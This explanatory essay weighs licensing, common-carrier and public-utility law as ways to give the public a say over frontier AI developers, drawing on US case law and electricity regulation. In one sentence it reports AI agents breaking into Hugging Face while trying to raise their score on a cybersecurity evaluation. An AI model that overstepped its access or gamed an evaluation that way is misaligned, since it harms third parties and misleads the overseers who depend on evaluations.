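# Public utility, common carrier and licensing rules as ways to give the public a say over AI developers

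## What a public mandate would require, and the three legal forms proposed

Public utility regulation, common carriage and licensing are three legal forms that governments use to control private businesses. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) recounts that utility law in the United States has covered railways, power companies, telephone networks, broadcasters and banks, and earlier wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. Scholars, politicians and some AI executives now propose one or another of these forms for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

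The proposals respond to the lack of a public mandate for the companies that develop AI. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. Only a few firms work at the frontier. In November 2025, a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of these firms, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one" (Fortune, 2025). He also said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI.

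### Six decisions that developers take themselves

The three legal forms differ mostly in which of six decisions they cover: starting a very large training run; using a new model inside the company, including for AI research, before or without a public release (internal deployment); releasing the model; publishing its weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with the hardware run a copy; choosing who gets access and at what price; and withdrawing or changing a model that people rely on.

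Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably the model does what its makers intend), according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic itself chose the standard, judged that it had fallen short, and set the length of the delay. A commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway, and the public has no procedure for finding out. OpenAI had paused its own training some months earlier, after AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face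 while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

Internal deployment gets less attention because outsiders rarely see it. Anthropic says that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that such a wait would have a larger effect than a six-week training delay. In his group's forecasting model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, while a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both figures are very uncertain.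 If they are even roughly right, rules that cover only what the public can buy would not cover one of the most important decisions: when a developer starts using a new model in its own research.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Nobody outside the companies has a vote in that debate. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

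The other three decisions also have precedents. Meta built a corporate strategy on publishing its LLaMA models, with some restrictions on use, as Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), noted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Vanderbilt Law School's *AI Neutrality* describes this episode as the case study in Ramzanali and Rajan (2026). In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after they complained.

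Some of these decisions are harder to reverse than others. A company can halt a training run or restore a customer's access, but it cannot recall published weights because anyone may have kept a copy.

### Five tests of a mandate

A public mandate is authority to make a decision, granted by the people the decision affects through a law or a body answerable to them. Those people must also be able to withdraw it. Legislators can learn a lot from favourable polls, but polls don't authorise anyone to stop or permit a particular training run. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, 63 percent favoured a pause in development and data center construction to allow time for safeguards, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

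Five working tests make the idea concrete enough to apply:

1. Enacted law: a legislature has passed a statute giving some public body power over the decision.
2. A published standard: that body has announced in advance what a developer must show.
3. A hearing: the people whom the decision affects, and not only the applicant, can put evidence and objections to the body before it decides.
4. Reviewable reasons: the body explains its decision, and a court can overturn it for breaking the law or for reasoning badly.
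5. Withdrawal: the body can suspend or revoke its approval, and the legislature can amend or repeal the statute.

Most of the requirements for a public mandate are old. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature holds its power on trust from the people, who may take it back, and that it must govern by published standing laws and known, authorised judges. The duty to hear people before deciding against them comes from the common law. Locke also held that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with modern agencies writing binding rules. American courts allow such rulemaking as long as Congress gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

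The arrangements of autumn 2026 do poorly on these tests. In late September the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that its drafters called "morally binding". Each company's board is to handle its audits, and no government body is responsible for collecting reports or punishing breaches, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Congress enacted nothing, and the companies hold no approval that could be revoked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission,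 oversees it. No federal agency oversees the AI companies' version.

Amodei has proposed something much closer to a mandate. In a passage quoted by Lifland, he says the government should be able to block commercial releases, and also internal training and deployment, that present an unacceptable risk to the public. It would do so under a "well-defined administrative process" that guards against arbitrary and secretive judgement calls. Lifland supports the power but doubts that the process can offer that much protection, because he thinks contested judgement calls are close to unavoidable in the current state of risk assessment. This problem affects the published standard most. An agency can easily publish a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, but "unacceptable risk" is harder to specify. Two competent experts can read the same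 evidence and disagree about whether a model crosses the line.

The five tests also don't address who takes part. Austin wants AI governance to be representative as well as transparent and accountable. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposing a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier labs and national governments. Even with a flawless statute, an American agency would answer only to Americans, although its decisions on frontier models would also affect people in other countries. The assembly would represent those people, but no company would have to obey it until a legislature made its conclusions binding. The five tests are therefore best read as a minimum, and it remains disputed whether an agency that passes them all has the public's consent.

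### How an agency makes rules and decides cases

An agency is a public body that a legislature has empowered to make rules or decide individual cases. Most US federal agencies follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Suppose Congress required anyone to get a permit from a new AI agency before starting a training run above a certain size.

The statute would set the limits of the agency's power. Under section 558 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), an agency may issue a binding rule or order, or impose a sanction, only within the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it. For example, an agency with power only over training runs could not order a developer to cut its prices.

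The agency would then begin rulemaking by publishing a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The proposal would set out how to measure the size of a run and what safety evidence an applicant must file. Anyone interested could then submit written data, views or arguments. The agency could also allow oral presentations, but section 553 does not require it to, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing service. The US Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) says the purpose of this procedure is to guarantee the public an opportunity to participate. After considering the comments, the agency would publish the final rule, usually at least 30 days before it takes effect.

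Two exceptions to notice and comment could matter a great deal for AI. According to the National Archives text, Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. An agency can also skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that they are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Officials who see AI as a race the country must win might invoke either exception.

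Once the rule is in force, a company applies for its permit and the agency decides that individual case, a process lawyers call adjudication. The APA's definition of a licence, in the definitions section at the National Archives, covers any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission". A bill that required models to be registered or approved could therefore create a licensing system without using the word "licence".

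The statute determines how much of a hearing the public gets at this stage. If Congress requires a decision on the record after an opportunity for a hearing, the APA prescribes elaborate, trial-like procedures. Otherwise it prescribes virtually none, and this informal adjudication is by far the most common form of government action, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, an overview by the Administrative Conference of the United States. A mandate could easily fail here, because citizens might comment at length on the general rule and then learn of the application to train a particular model only after the agency had granted it.

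Congress defined a "rule" to include the approval of future rates, even for a single company. The public therefore normally has the right to comment on a federal agency's decision about a company's prices, but may not have that right when the agency decides on the company's licence.

The last stage is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency acted within the law and gave adequate reasons. A judge can set aside a decision if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority under the statute or was made without a required procedure. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice, but it does not have to prove the choice correct. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges also interpret ambiguous statutes without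 deferring to the agency's reading, so they would decide much of what a vaguely worded AI statute means.

Before revoking a permit, an agency must normally warn the holder in writing and give it a chance to comply, unless the holder broke the rules wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. Revocation helps little once a model's weights have been published, so approval must come before publication to be useful.

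### Three forms, three questions

Licensing, common carriage and utility regulation can all run on this machinery. They differ in the question that the regulator puts to the business.

A licence is permission from a public body to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Wheeler's example in the Brookings essay is the English alehouse. In 1552 Parliament required pubs to hold licences to control the "abuses and disorders" in them. Wheeler notes that licensing both excludes anyone without a licence and imposes duties on licence holders, including some responsibility for how their customers behave.

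A common carrier must serve anyone who asks, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Utility regulation governs the terms on which a private business provides an essential service, and it usually controls market entry, prices and quality.

Taxi rules can take one, two or all three of these forms. A city that only checks drivers' records and issues permits is licensing them. If it also forbids drivers to turn away an orderly passenger who can pay, they have a common carrier's duty as well. If it then caps the number of cabs, fixes the fare and inspects the cars, it is regulating taxis much as a state regulates a power company. In most of Pennsylvania, the Public Utility Commission oversees taxis. Electricity is the standard case of all three forms together. States give a power company a monopoly territory and, in exchange, require it to serve the customers there and control its prices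 and investment, as Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* explains.

For AI, the choice of legal form determines which of the six decisions come under public control. A legislature can require a licence for any of them, because it can define which acts are forbidden without one, such as training above a threshold, using a model internally or publishing weights. Common carriage governs access and price, but very little that happens before a model is offered to users. Ramzanali and Rajan recommend a rule of this kind, which would bar companies that let outsiders connect to their models from discriminating unreasonably among similar users in access, speed, cost or quality. A developer could comply fully and still decide alone what to train and whether to release it.

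Utility regulators control prices and quality, and often whether a company may withdraw a service, but utility regulation has traditionally aimed to promote services rather than restrain them. Sitaraman's list of its aims includes building infrastructure at scale, keeping service continuous and reliable, preventing monopoly abuses and widening access, and he stresses that some of these speed an industry's growth. A utility commission generally assumes that the public needs the service. Licensing is more useful for giving a public body the power to refuse a training run. So is the one part of utility law that works like a licence, the certificate of public convenience and necessity. This is a permit to enter a market or build a facility, and a regulator grants it only after finding a public need.

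## Public utility status, and whether AI companies fit it

American law has never had a fixed definition of a public utility. Judges decided case by case which private businesses owe duties to the public, mostly in lawsuits by owners who objected to price controls. Three of those lawsuits, over grain, meat and milk, explain why a legislature today could put almost any AI company under utility rules.

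### From grain elevators to milk

In the early 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way east. Steam-powered warehouses called elevators lifted it out of railway cars, stored it and loaded it onto ships. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators, and every January they published the storage rates they had agreed on. In 1871 Illinois capped those rates and required operators to get a licence from a county court and post a $10,000 bond. Munn and Scott, who had built their elevator nine years earlier, ignored the law. After the state fined them, they argued that the law had deprived them of property without due process.

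Munn and Scott lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed a phrase from Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" stops being purely private. Waite reasoned that an owner who puts property to such a use in effect grants the public an interest in it, and must accept public control for as long as the use continues. The grain elevators qualified because the grain had to pass through them and the nine firms set prices together, which gave them a "virtual" monopoly. This held even though the business was new and Munn and Scott had entered it before the legislature acted. Waite added that voters could remove legislators who abused the power.

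Justice Stephen Field dissented. He thought that Hale had meant only owners who dedicated their property to public use or accepted special privileges from the government, and that Munn and Scott had done neither. He wrote that a tailor's shop would still be private even if a constitutional convention declared it a public workshop. Field feared that the majority's reasoning would let a legislature set prices in any useful business.

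By the 1920s most of the justices shared some of that fear. As Post recounts in *The Taft Court*, they developed a doctrine under which they struck down all price fixing for property not "affected with a public interest", so they had to decide which businesses met that test. Kansas had declared that the food, clothing and fuel industries did, and had given a three-judge industrial tribunal the power to fix wages in them. The tribunal ordered a small meat packer with 300 employees to raise its pay, and the company refused.

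In *Chas. Wolff Packing Company v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923), Chief Justice William Howard Taft of the U.S. Supreme Court listed three kinds of business whose public interest justified some regulation. They were businesses with a government grant that obliged them to serve the public, such as railways; a few occupations that governments had regulated since the earliest times, such as inns, cabs and grist mills; and businesses that had begun as private but become public as circumstances changed. A legislature could not put a business in the third group just by declaring it public. Courts would decide that from the facts, and in nearly all the earlier cases they had found an indispensable service whose owner could otherwise impose exorbitant charges and arbitrary control. Taft doubted that meat packing qualified, since national competition set its prices. He held that even if it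 did, Kansas could not fix its wages.

Taft also said a railway that accepts a franchise must keep running unless it can only operate at a continuous loss. But an owner whose business has become public through changed conditions, he said, "may stop at will", even if the business is profitable.

The list lasted eleven years, until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Nebbia v. New York* in 1934. During the Depression, price-cutting had pushed the income of New York's dairy farmers below their costs, and a state board set a minimum shop price for milk of nine cents a quart. The state convicted Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, of selling it for less. Nebbia argued that the milk business was not a public utility, was not a monopoly and held no franchise. The Court agreed with him on all three points but still upheld the minimum price. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that there was no closed class of businesses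 "affected with a public interest", and that the phrase meant only that the government had an adequate reason to control an industry for the public good. He pointed out that the Court had already upheld price caps on a grain elevator in North Dakota, although about six hundred elevators stood along the same railway line.

The remaining test is easy for a legislature to pass. An economic regulation satisfies due process if it is reasonably related to a proper purpose and is neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. Congress would not have to prove that OpenAI resembles a railway before regulating its prices, though other constitutional limits, such as the protection of speech, would still apply. "Public utility" is now mainly a status that statutes confer. Resemblance to traditional utilities still matters in practice because lawmakers designed utility rules for a certain kind of business, and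 the rules may work badly on others.

### What utilities have in common

Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, describes the historical test for public utility status as one of family resemblance. There was never a fixed checklist, but he finds several features that public utilities tended to share.

Utilities are usually inputs to other activities. Most people want electricity for light, refrigeration and working machines. Utilities also tend to sell services that customers cannot trade among themselves, which gives the provider power over them. A shopkeeper can store flour or resell it, but a household whose power company cuts it off has no other supply.

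Finally, something usually keeps competition from protecting customers. One or a few firms may be able to supply the whole market more cheaply than many could, which economists call a natural monopoly or oligopoly. Network effects can make a service more valuable as more people join. Switching may cost so much that a provider has an effective monopoly over its existing customers. Or firms in the same business may need to connect with one another, as national postal services do.

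### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Some AI companies fit the description of a public utility much better than others. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) divides the industry into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications.

Hardware is extremely concentrated. When Sitaraman and Narechania wrote, Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, sold the machines needed to make the smallest chips, for $150 million to $200 million each. Every other layer depends on these products. But a chip is a good, so its buyer can resell it or keep using it for years after a dispute with the seller. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest making chip companies serve customers equally, at least until manufacturing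 capacity becomes more widely available, which is closer to rationing in a shortage than to permanent utility status.

Cloud computing fits much better. Cloud companies rent out computing capacity, which almost everything in AI requires, and customers lose access when their contracts end. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly two-thirds of the market. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a research summary from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, valued that market at $600 billion in September 2025. Entering the market takes enormous capital, and switching providers is expensive too. Cloud companies charge fees for moving data out and sign customers to multi-year contracts, and a customer's engineers would have to learn a new provider's systems. Ramzanali adds that the three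 firms are expanding into other layers, and that their exclusivity agreements and preferential allocation of computing power keep out new competitors.

Models are harder to classify. Access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's model, is plainly a service. The Accelerator describes countless start-ups as dependent on models that a few companies control, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training a frontier model has a high upfront cost, while serving each additional customer costs comparatively little, which favours large firms. Data from users can also improve a model and so attract more users. Narechania has argued that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly even under narrow definitions of the term. Yet at least three companies compete to sell frontier models, which is hard to reconcile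 with a natural monopoly but consistent with a natural oligopoly.

Most applications don't look like utilities. A program that drafts contracts or plans holidays is usually an end product, and a competitor can build another on the same model. An application could look more like a utility if it held years of a customer's records in a form that no rival could read. For now, application makers are more often the customers whom utility rules would protect. Many buy model access from companies that also sell competing applications.

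### Separation, neutrality and interoperability

The main tools Sitaraman and Narechania take from utility law target that conflict of interest. They all apply before any harm occurs, whereas antitrust enforcement usually begins after a company has abused its power and proceeds one lawsuit at a time.

Structural separation limits the lines of business a company may enter. If Congress separated cloud computing from the layers above it, a cloud company would have no models of its own to favour over its customers' models. The rule is also fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to establish what businesses a company is in, rather than monitor how it treats thousands of customers.

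A non-discrimination rule would require the company to treat outside firms as it treats its own divisions, without breaking it up. The rule must cover prices, or a company could formally offer access to everyone but charge rivals a prohibitive rate. Regulators sometimes go further and set the price themselves.

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch providers, as when telephone companies must let departing customers keep their numbers. A comparable rule for AI might let a developer train a model on one company's cloud and run it on another's. Sitaraman and Narechania also raise the possibility of mandatory federated learning, in which firms improve a shared model while each keeps its own data, so that no single firm collects all the benefit from its users.

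In October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, proposed separation in a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which has not been introduced as a bill. Her announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), names the structural separation in national bank charters as one of the framework's models. Under the framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Amazon, which has its headquarters in her district, sells cloud computing and develops its own Nova models. Jayapal told an interviewer that Amazon Web Services would have to divest one side or the other, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. The Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929.

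Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define "AI company" or say how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. It is unclear, for example, whether a model developer that builds data centres only for its own use would have to sell them. Ramzanali is more cautious about separation and would use it only if necessary, alongside interoperability and non-discrimination rules.

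Separation would change ownership but would have almost no effect on the six decisions about frontier models. A developer that rents all its computing power would already comply, and could start a training run or release a model as before.

### The argument for utility status, premise by premise

Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, with electric infrastructure. Spelled out, the argument for applying utility law to their developers has four steps:

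1. Many other activities depend on frontier models.
2. Customers receive the models as a service that the provider can cut off.
3. Competition does not protect those customers well enough.
4. Utility duties, such as fair access and reasonable prices, would protect them.

Dependence is the easiest of these to accept, at least for software companies, and it is likely to grow. Whether a provider can cut customers off depends on how it distributes the model. Anthropic could end Windsurf's access to Claude because Windsurf reached Claude through Anthropic. An open-weight model is much more like a good, because a company that has downloaded it keeps its copy whatever the developer does next, and can run it on its own machines or on any cloud that will host it.

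The argument is most open to attack on competition. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, suggests that even if Claude is the best model, the second or third best will be more than enough for the average person, who can choose based on price or on trust in the company and its home country. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model about as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Monopolists rarely cut prices so sharply. Taft would probably have considered this market closer to meat packing than to the Chicago grain elevators.

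Supporters of utility status have good replies, but the replies support a narrower claim. Prices have fallen for a fixed level of ability, but a company selling tools to professional programmers may need the best model available because its rivals will have it. Having only three suppliers may cause trouble for that company, particularly if one of them also competes with it. Open weights help less than they seem to when the customer must rent computing power from one of three cloud companies to run them. Competition could also shrink quickly. The Accelerator's March 2026 paper *After the AI Crash* warns that trillions of dollars of AI investment could end in an economy-wide crash, and some of today's rivals might not survive one.

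The evidence is therefore much stronger for the cloud than for models. For models, it supports a rule against unfair refusals and discrimination, such as the neutrality rule Ramzanali and Rajan proposed after the Windsurf episode, but it does not yet show that regulators need to control prices.

Utility duties protect customers from being overcharged, excluded or abandoned, but many people want public control of frontier AI for other reasons. The Jacobin article itself begins with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A duty to serve everyone on fair terms would not reduce that danger, and could increase it by making developers slower to refuse suspicious customers. Equal access to cloud computing would also make it easier for more companies to train powerful models, which is good for competition but may be bad for safety.

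Safety regulation does not depend on showing a monopoly either. Drug companies compete and still need approval before they sell a new medicine. Ten frontier developers competing fiercely would be poor candidates for utility status, but they might be more dangerous than one, since each would have a reason to hurry.

### Metaphor and public ownership

The term "utility" is often used for two other ideas. Sitaraman quotes a 2026 remark in which Altman said that he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". The comparison is about how common and useful the product will be, and it does not commit OpenAI to any of the duties that come with the legal status of a public utility.

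Public ownership differs from utility regulation, which leaves a company's profits and management with its private owners. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 proposal would give the public shares in AI companies. A controlling shareholder could in principle direct all six decisions, including those that utility law barely touches. A small stake would give the public money and some votes, but no power to stop a training run.

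Government ownership might not give the public more of a say. The International Economic Law and Policy post argues that it would bring strong bureaucratic oversight, and that having a few government experts decide technical questions without much transparency is "not necessarily the democratic ideal". The same objection applies to regulatory agencies, but an agency normally has to follow a published procedure and give reasons that a court can review. A government voting its shares in a boardroom may have to do neither. A shareholding could easily do worse than a regulator on the five tests of a mandate.

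Governments can also run their own service alongside private ones, which Sitaraman and Narechania call a public option. Examples include public libraries and the Postal Service's parcel post. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) recommends combining public options with utility-style regulation. A public cloud would give researchers and small companies an alternative to private providers and might push private prices down, but it would not give anyone authority over what a private developer trains.

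### Which of the six decisions utility status reaches

Public utility rules would be easy to apply to access and price. A regulator could order a developer to restore service to a customer it had cut off, or to offer competitors the same terms it gives its own products.

Withdrawal is a harder issue. Taft's remark about quitting is still useful on this point, although *Nebbia* ended much of the doctrine around it. A company that became essential by accident has a better claim to stop when it likes than one that accepted a duty of continuous service in return for a government grant. A legislature that wanted notice and a hearing before a developer retired a model such as GPT-4o would therefore have a stronger legal position if it wrote the duty into a charter. Even then, it probably could not make the company run the model indefinitely at a loss.

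Public utility rules would mostly not cover internal deployment. A strict non-discrimination rule might stop a developer from giving its own coding product a new model months before competing products could have it. But the rule would not apply when the developer uses the same model for AI research, because that involves no sale to a customer. Public utility rules would not cover publishing weights either, and a regulator concerned only with access might welcome publication because it weakens a developer's hold over its customers.

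Among public utility rules, only entry restrictions can govern the training and release of AI models. Sitaraman and Narechania note that legislatures have restricted entry to keep services safe, prevent wasteful duplication of expensive facilities and ensure service for unprofitable customers. They suggest that entry rules could keep foundation models from posing substantial risks to health and safety, and that licensed cloud companies could be required to verify their customers, as banks do. Cloud companies would then probably know about a very large training run before it began. Forbidding the run would require a certificate rule like the one electricity regulators have long applied to power plants.

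## How electricity regulation gives the public a say

In many American states, a company that wants to build a large power plant must first get a certificate of public convenience and necessity from a state commission. When the company later wants to raise its prices, the commission holds a rate case, a formal proceeding in which it examines the company's costs and decides what customers will pay. Customers, neighbours and environmental groups can take part in both proceedings and can challenge the result in court.

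### Permission to build

North Carolina passed its certificate law in 1965 to help curb the building of more power plants than an area needed, as Judge Vaughn explained in a ruling on an application by the utility Duke Energy. This matters to customers because they usually pay for a regulated plant through their bills, even if it turns out larger than they need.

Wisconsin requires a certificate for any power plant of 100 megawatts or more, and the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Power Plant Review Process* explains the procedure to citizens. The applicant files evidence that the plant is needed, describes its size, cost and likely environmental effects, and must propose at least one alternative site. The commission's staff can demand more data. They notify nearby landowners, local officials, libraries and the media, and study the environmental effects with the state's Department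 of Natural Resources.

The commission then holds a public hearing, where anyone may speak or submit written comments. It also holds a trial-like hearing for the formal parties to the case, with expert witnesses and cross-examination. A person or group with a substantial interest can become a party, called an intervenor, and can ask the commission to cover some of the cost of taking part. Three commissioners review the whole record and decide in an open meeting. They can approve, refuse or modify the plant, and their written decision imposes conditions on construction. The review generally takes six months to a year once the application is complete, and the legal limit is 360 days.

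Citizens can comment when the commission first announces a project. These comments help staff decide which effects to study, but they don't enter the official record that the commissioners review. Citizens who want the commissioners to read an objection must submit it during the later comment period for the hearing.

Intervenors can bring expertise that ordinary citizens lack. When Alabama Power applied to build a gas-fired unit called Barry 8, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, commissioned testimony from an expert, Rachel Wilson. According to Synapse Energy's *Review of Alabama Power's Request for a Certificate of Public Convenience* (2019), Wilson examined whether the company needed the capacity and described the alternatives it should have considered.

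Courts can overturn a certificate if the commission excludes the public. In *Hempstead County Hunting Club, Inc. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (Baker, 2009), the court reversed the certificate for a coal plant in Arkansas after a hunting club and several landowning companies appealed. The commission had ruled on the need for more power in a separate, earlier case, which it had announced only on its website. According to the opinion, it had never considered alternatives to the plant.

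Commissions rarely refuse a plant outright, but on 18 September 2026 North Carolina's rejected Duke's proposal for a 255-megawatt gas turbine to run during peak demand. The vote was three to one, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Duke's $584M NC Gas Peaker Denied Over Data Center Cost Worries* (2026). Skibell's *Citing Trump, GOP regulators reject gas plant for Amazon data center* (2026) reports that the plant would primarily have served a 21-building Amazon data centre. The three commissioners who voted against it, all Republicans, said Duke had not shown how it would protect other customers from the cost. They cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement brokered by the White House, in which utilities and technology companies promised that ordinary customers would not pay for data centres' power.

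DiGangi (2026), in *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost*, adds that Duke had not established how much of the plant was for data centres. Duke replied that the plant was part of the cheapest way to keep supply reliable, and it may apply again. The burden of proof was on Duke to show that the plant was needed.

### Proving the need for a training run

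Suppose Congress required a certificate for every training run above a certain size. A developer would file the run's size, cost and purpose, a forecast of the model's abilities, and its plans for testing and security. To prove need, it would have to name something the public lacks, such as a way to find flaws in hospital software before attackers do, and show that existing models can't provide it. It would also have to compare the run with alternatives, such as training an existing model further, building a smaller specialised one, or doing the same run six months later with better safeguards.

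Security researchers, trade unions and rival developers could intervene. The agency could approve the training run with conditions, such as requiring outside evaluators to test the model at fixed points during training and before the company uses it internally.

It would be much harder to prove the need for a new model than for a new power plant. A utility can count its customers and forecast their consumption. Demand for a new model often appears only after people have tried it, and developers can't fully predict a model's abilities before training it. A strict agency might therefore refuse nearly every application, while a lenient one might accept a list of paying customers as proof.

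Certificate laws protect electricity customers from paying for wasteful plants, but a developer's investors bear most of the loss from a wasteful training run. The public's main reason to stop a run is danger, including to people who will never use the model. A model could be badly needed and still too dangerous to train, so Congress would have to make safety a separate ground for refusal.

A 360-day review would also be a very long delay in an industry where a company's six-week pause makes news. The Wisconsin Legislature has created a faster track for some power projects. Their certificates take effect automatically unless the commission objects within 30 business days of telling the applicant that its application is complete. If Congress copied this rule for AI, an agency with too few experts could approve dangerous training runs by missing the deadline.

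Commissions can also reconsider whether a project is needed after construction has begun. In the early 1980s the Pennsylvania commission refused to approve the sale of securities to finance a second nuclear reactor at Limerick, and the company suspended construction. In August 1984 the commission ordered the company to show why finishing the reactor would be in the public interest, according to the opinion in *Barasch v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission*. The issues included whether the region needed the capacity and whether alternatives would be more cost-effective. An AI agency could also stop a training run partway through. The developer would keep a saved copy of the partly trained model and could resume later, although its chips might stand idle in the meantime.

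### How a rate case sets prices

NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a primer from the national association of utility commissioners, gives the basic formula for the revenue a company may collect in a year. Slightly simplified, it is:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)

The capital invested, or rate base, is what the company originally paid for the plant that serves its customers, minus the depreciation it has already charged. The allowed return covers interest to lenders and profit for shareholders.

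A hypothetical utility spends $500 million a year on fuel, wages and maintenance. Depreciation is $100 million, taxes are $50 million, and the rate base is $2 billion. Half the capital came from lenders at 5 percent interest and half from shareholders, for whom the commission allows a 10 percent return, so the average return is 7.5 percent, or $150 million. Adding this to the expenses, depreciation and taxes gives a revenue requirement of $800 million. If the utility sells 8 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents each.

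The parties can dispute any of these figures. If the commission finds that the utility spent money imprudently, or that a plant is not "used and useful", it can refuse to make customers pay for it. The return on equity is usually among the most controversial items. In this example, one percentage point is worth $10 million a year to shareholders. The commission must also divide the $800 million among households, shops and factories, and if one group wins a lower share, the others pay more.

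The procedure resembles the trial-like part of a certificate case. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018) lists the stages, starting with filing and intervention, followed by the exchange of evidence, expert and public testimony, settlement talks and closing arguments, and ending with the order and any appeal. Cases generally take eight to 12 months, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

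Many states employ a consumer advocate, a public lawyer who argues for customers in these cases. Environmental groups, cities and large industrial users also often intervene. The commissioners are supposed to weigh all these interests. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, but voters elect them in about ten. Georgia's voters replaced two of their commissioners in November 2025, after a campaign about rising power bills.

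### The floor under prices

A commission can't cut prices as far as customers might like, because the Constitution forbids the government from taking a company's property without fair compensation. The leading case began in 1938, when Cleveland and Akron complained that Hope Natural Gas was charging too much for gas it sold to their local supplier.

The Federal Power Commission started with the $52 million that Hope's interstate property had cost. It subtracted $22.3 million for wear and for gas already extracted, then added about $4.1 million, mostly for working capital and future investment. It allowed Hope a return of 6.5 percent on the resulting $33.7 million, or about $2.2 million a year. Hope had been earning at least $5.8 million. The company wanted 8 percent on $66 million, or almost $5.3 million a year. It based the $66 million on what its property would cost to rebuild.

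The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the commission in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). Justice William O. Douglas wrote that judges should look at the result of a rate order, not the method behind it. Under the ruling, shareholders should earn about as much as they could in other businesses with similar risks, and enough for the company to keep its credit and attract capital. A company that challenges a rate order has to show convincingly that the order's consequences are unjust.

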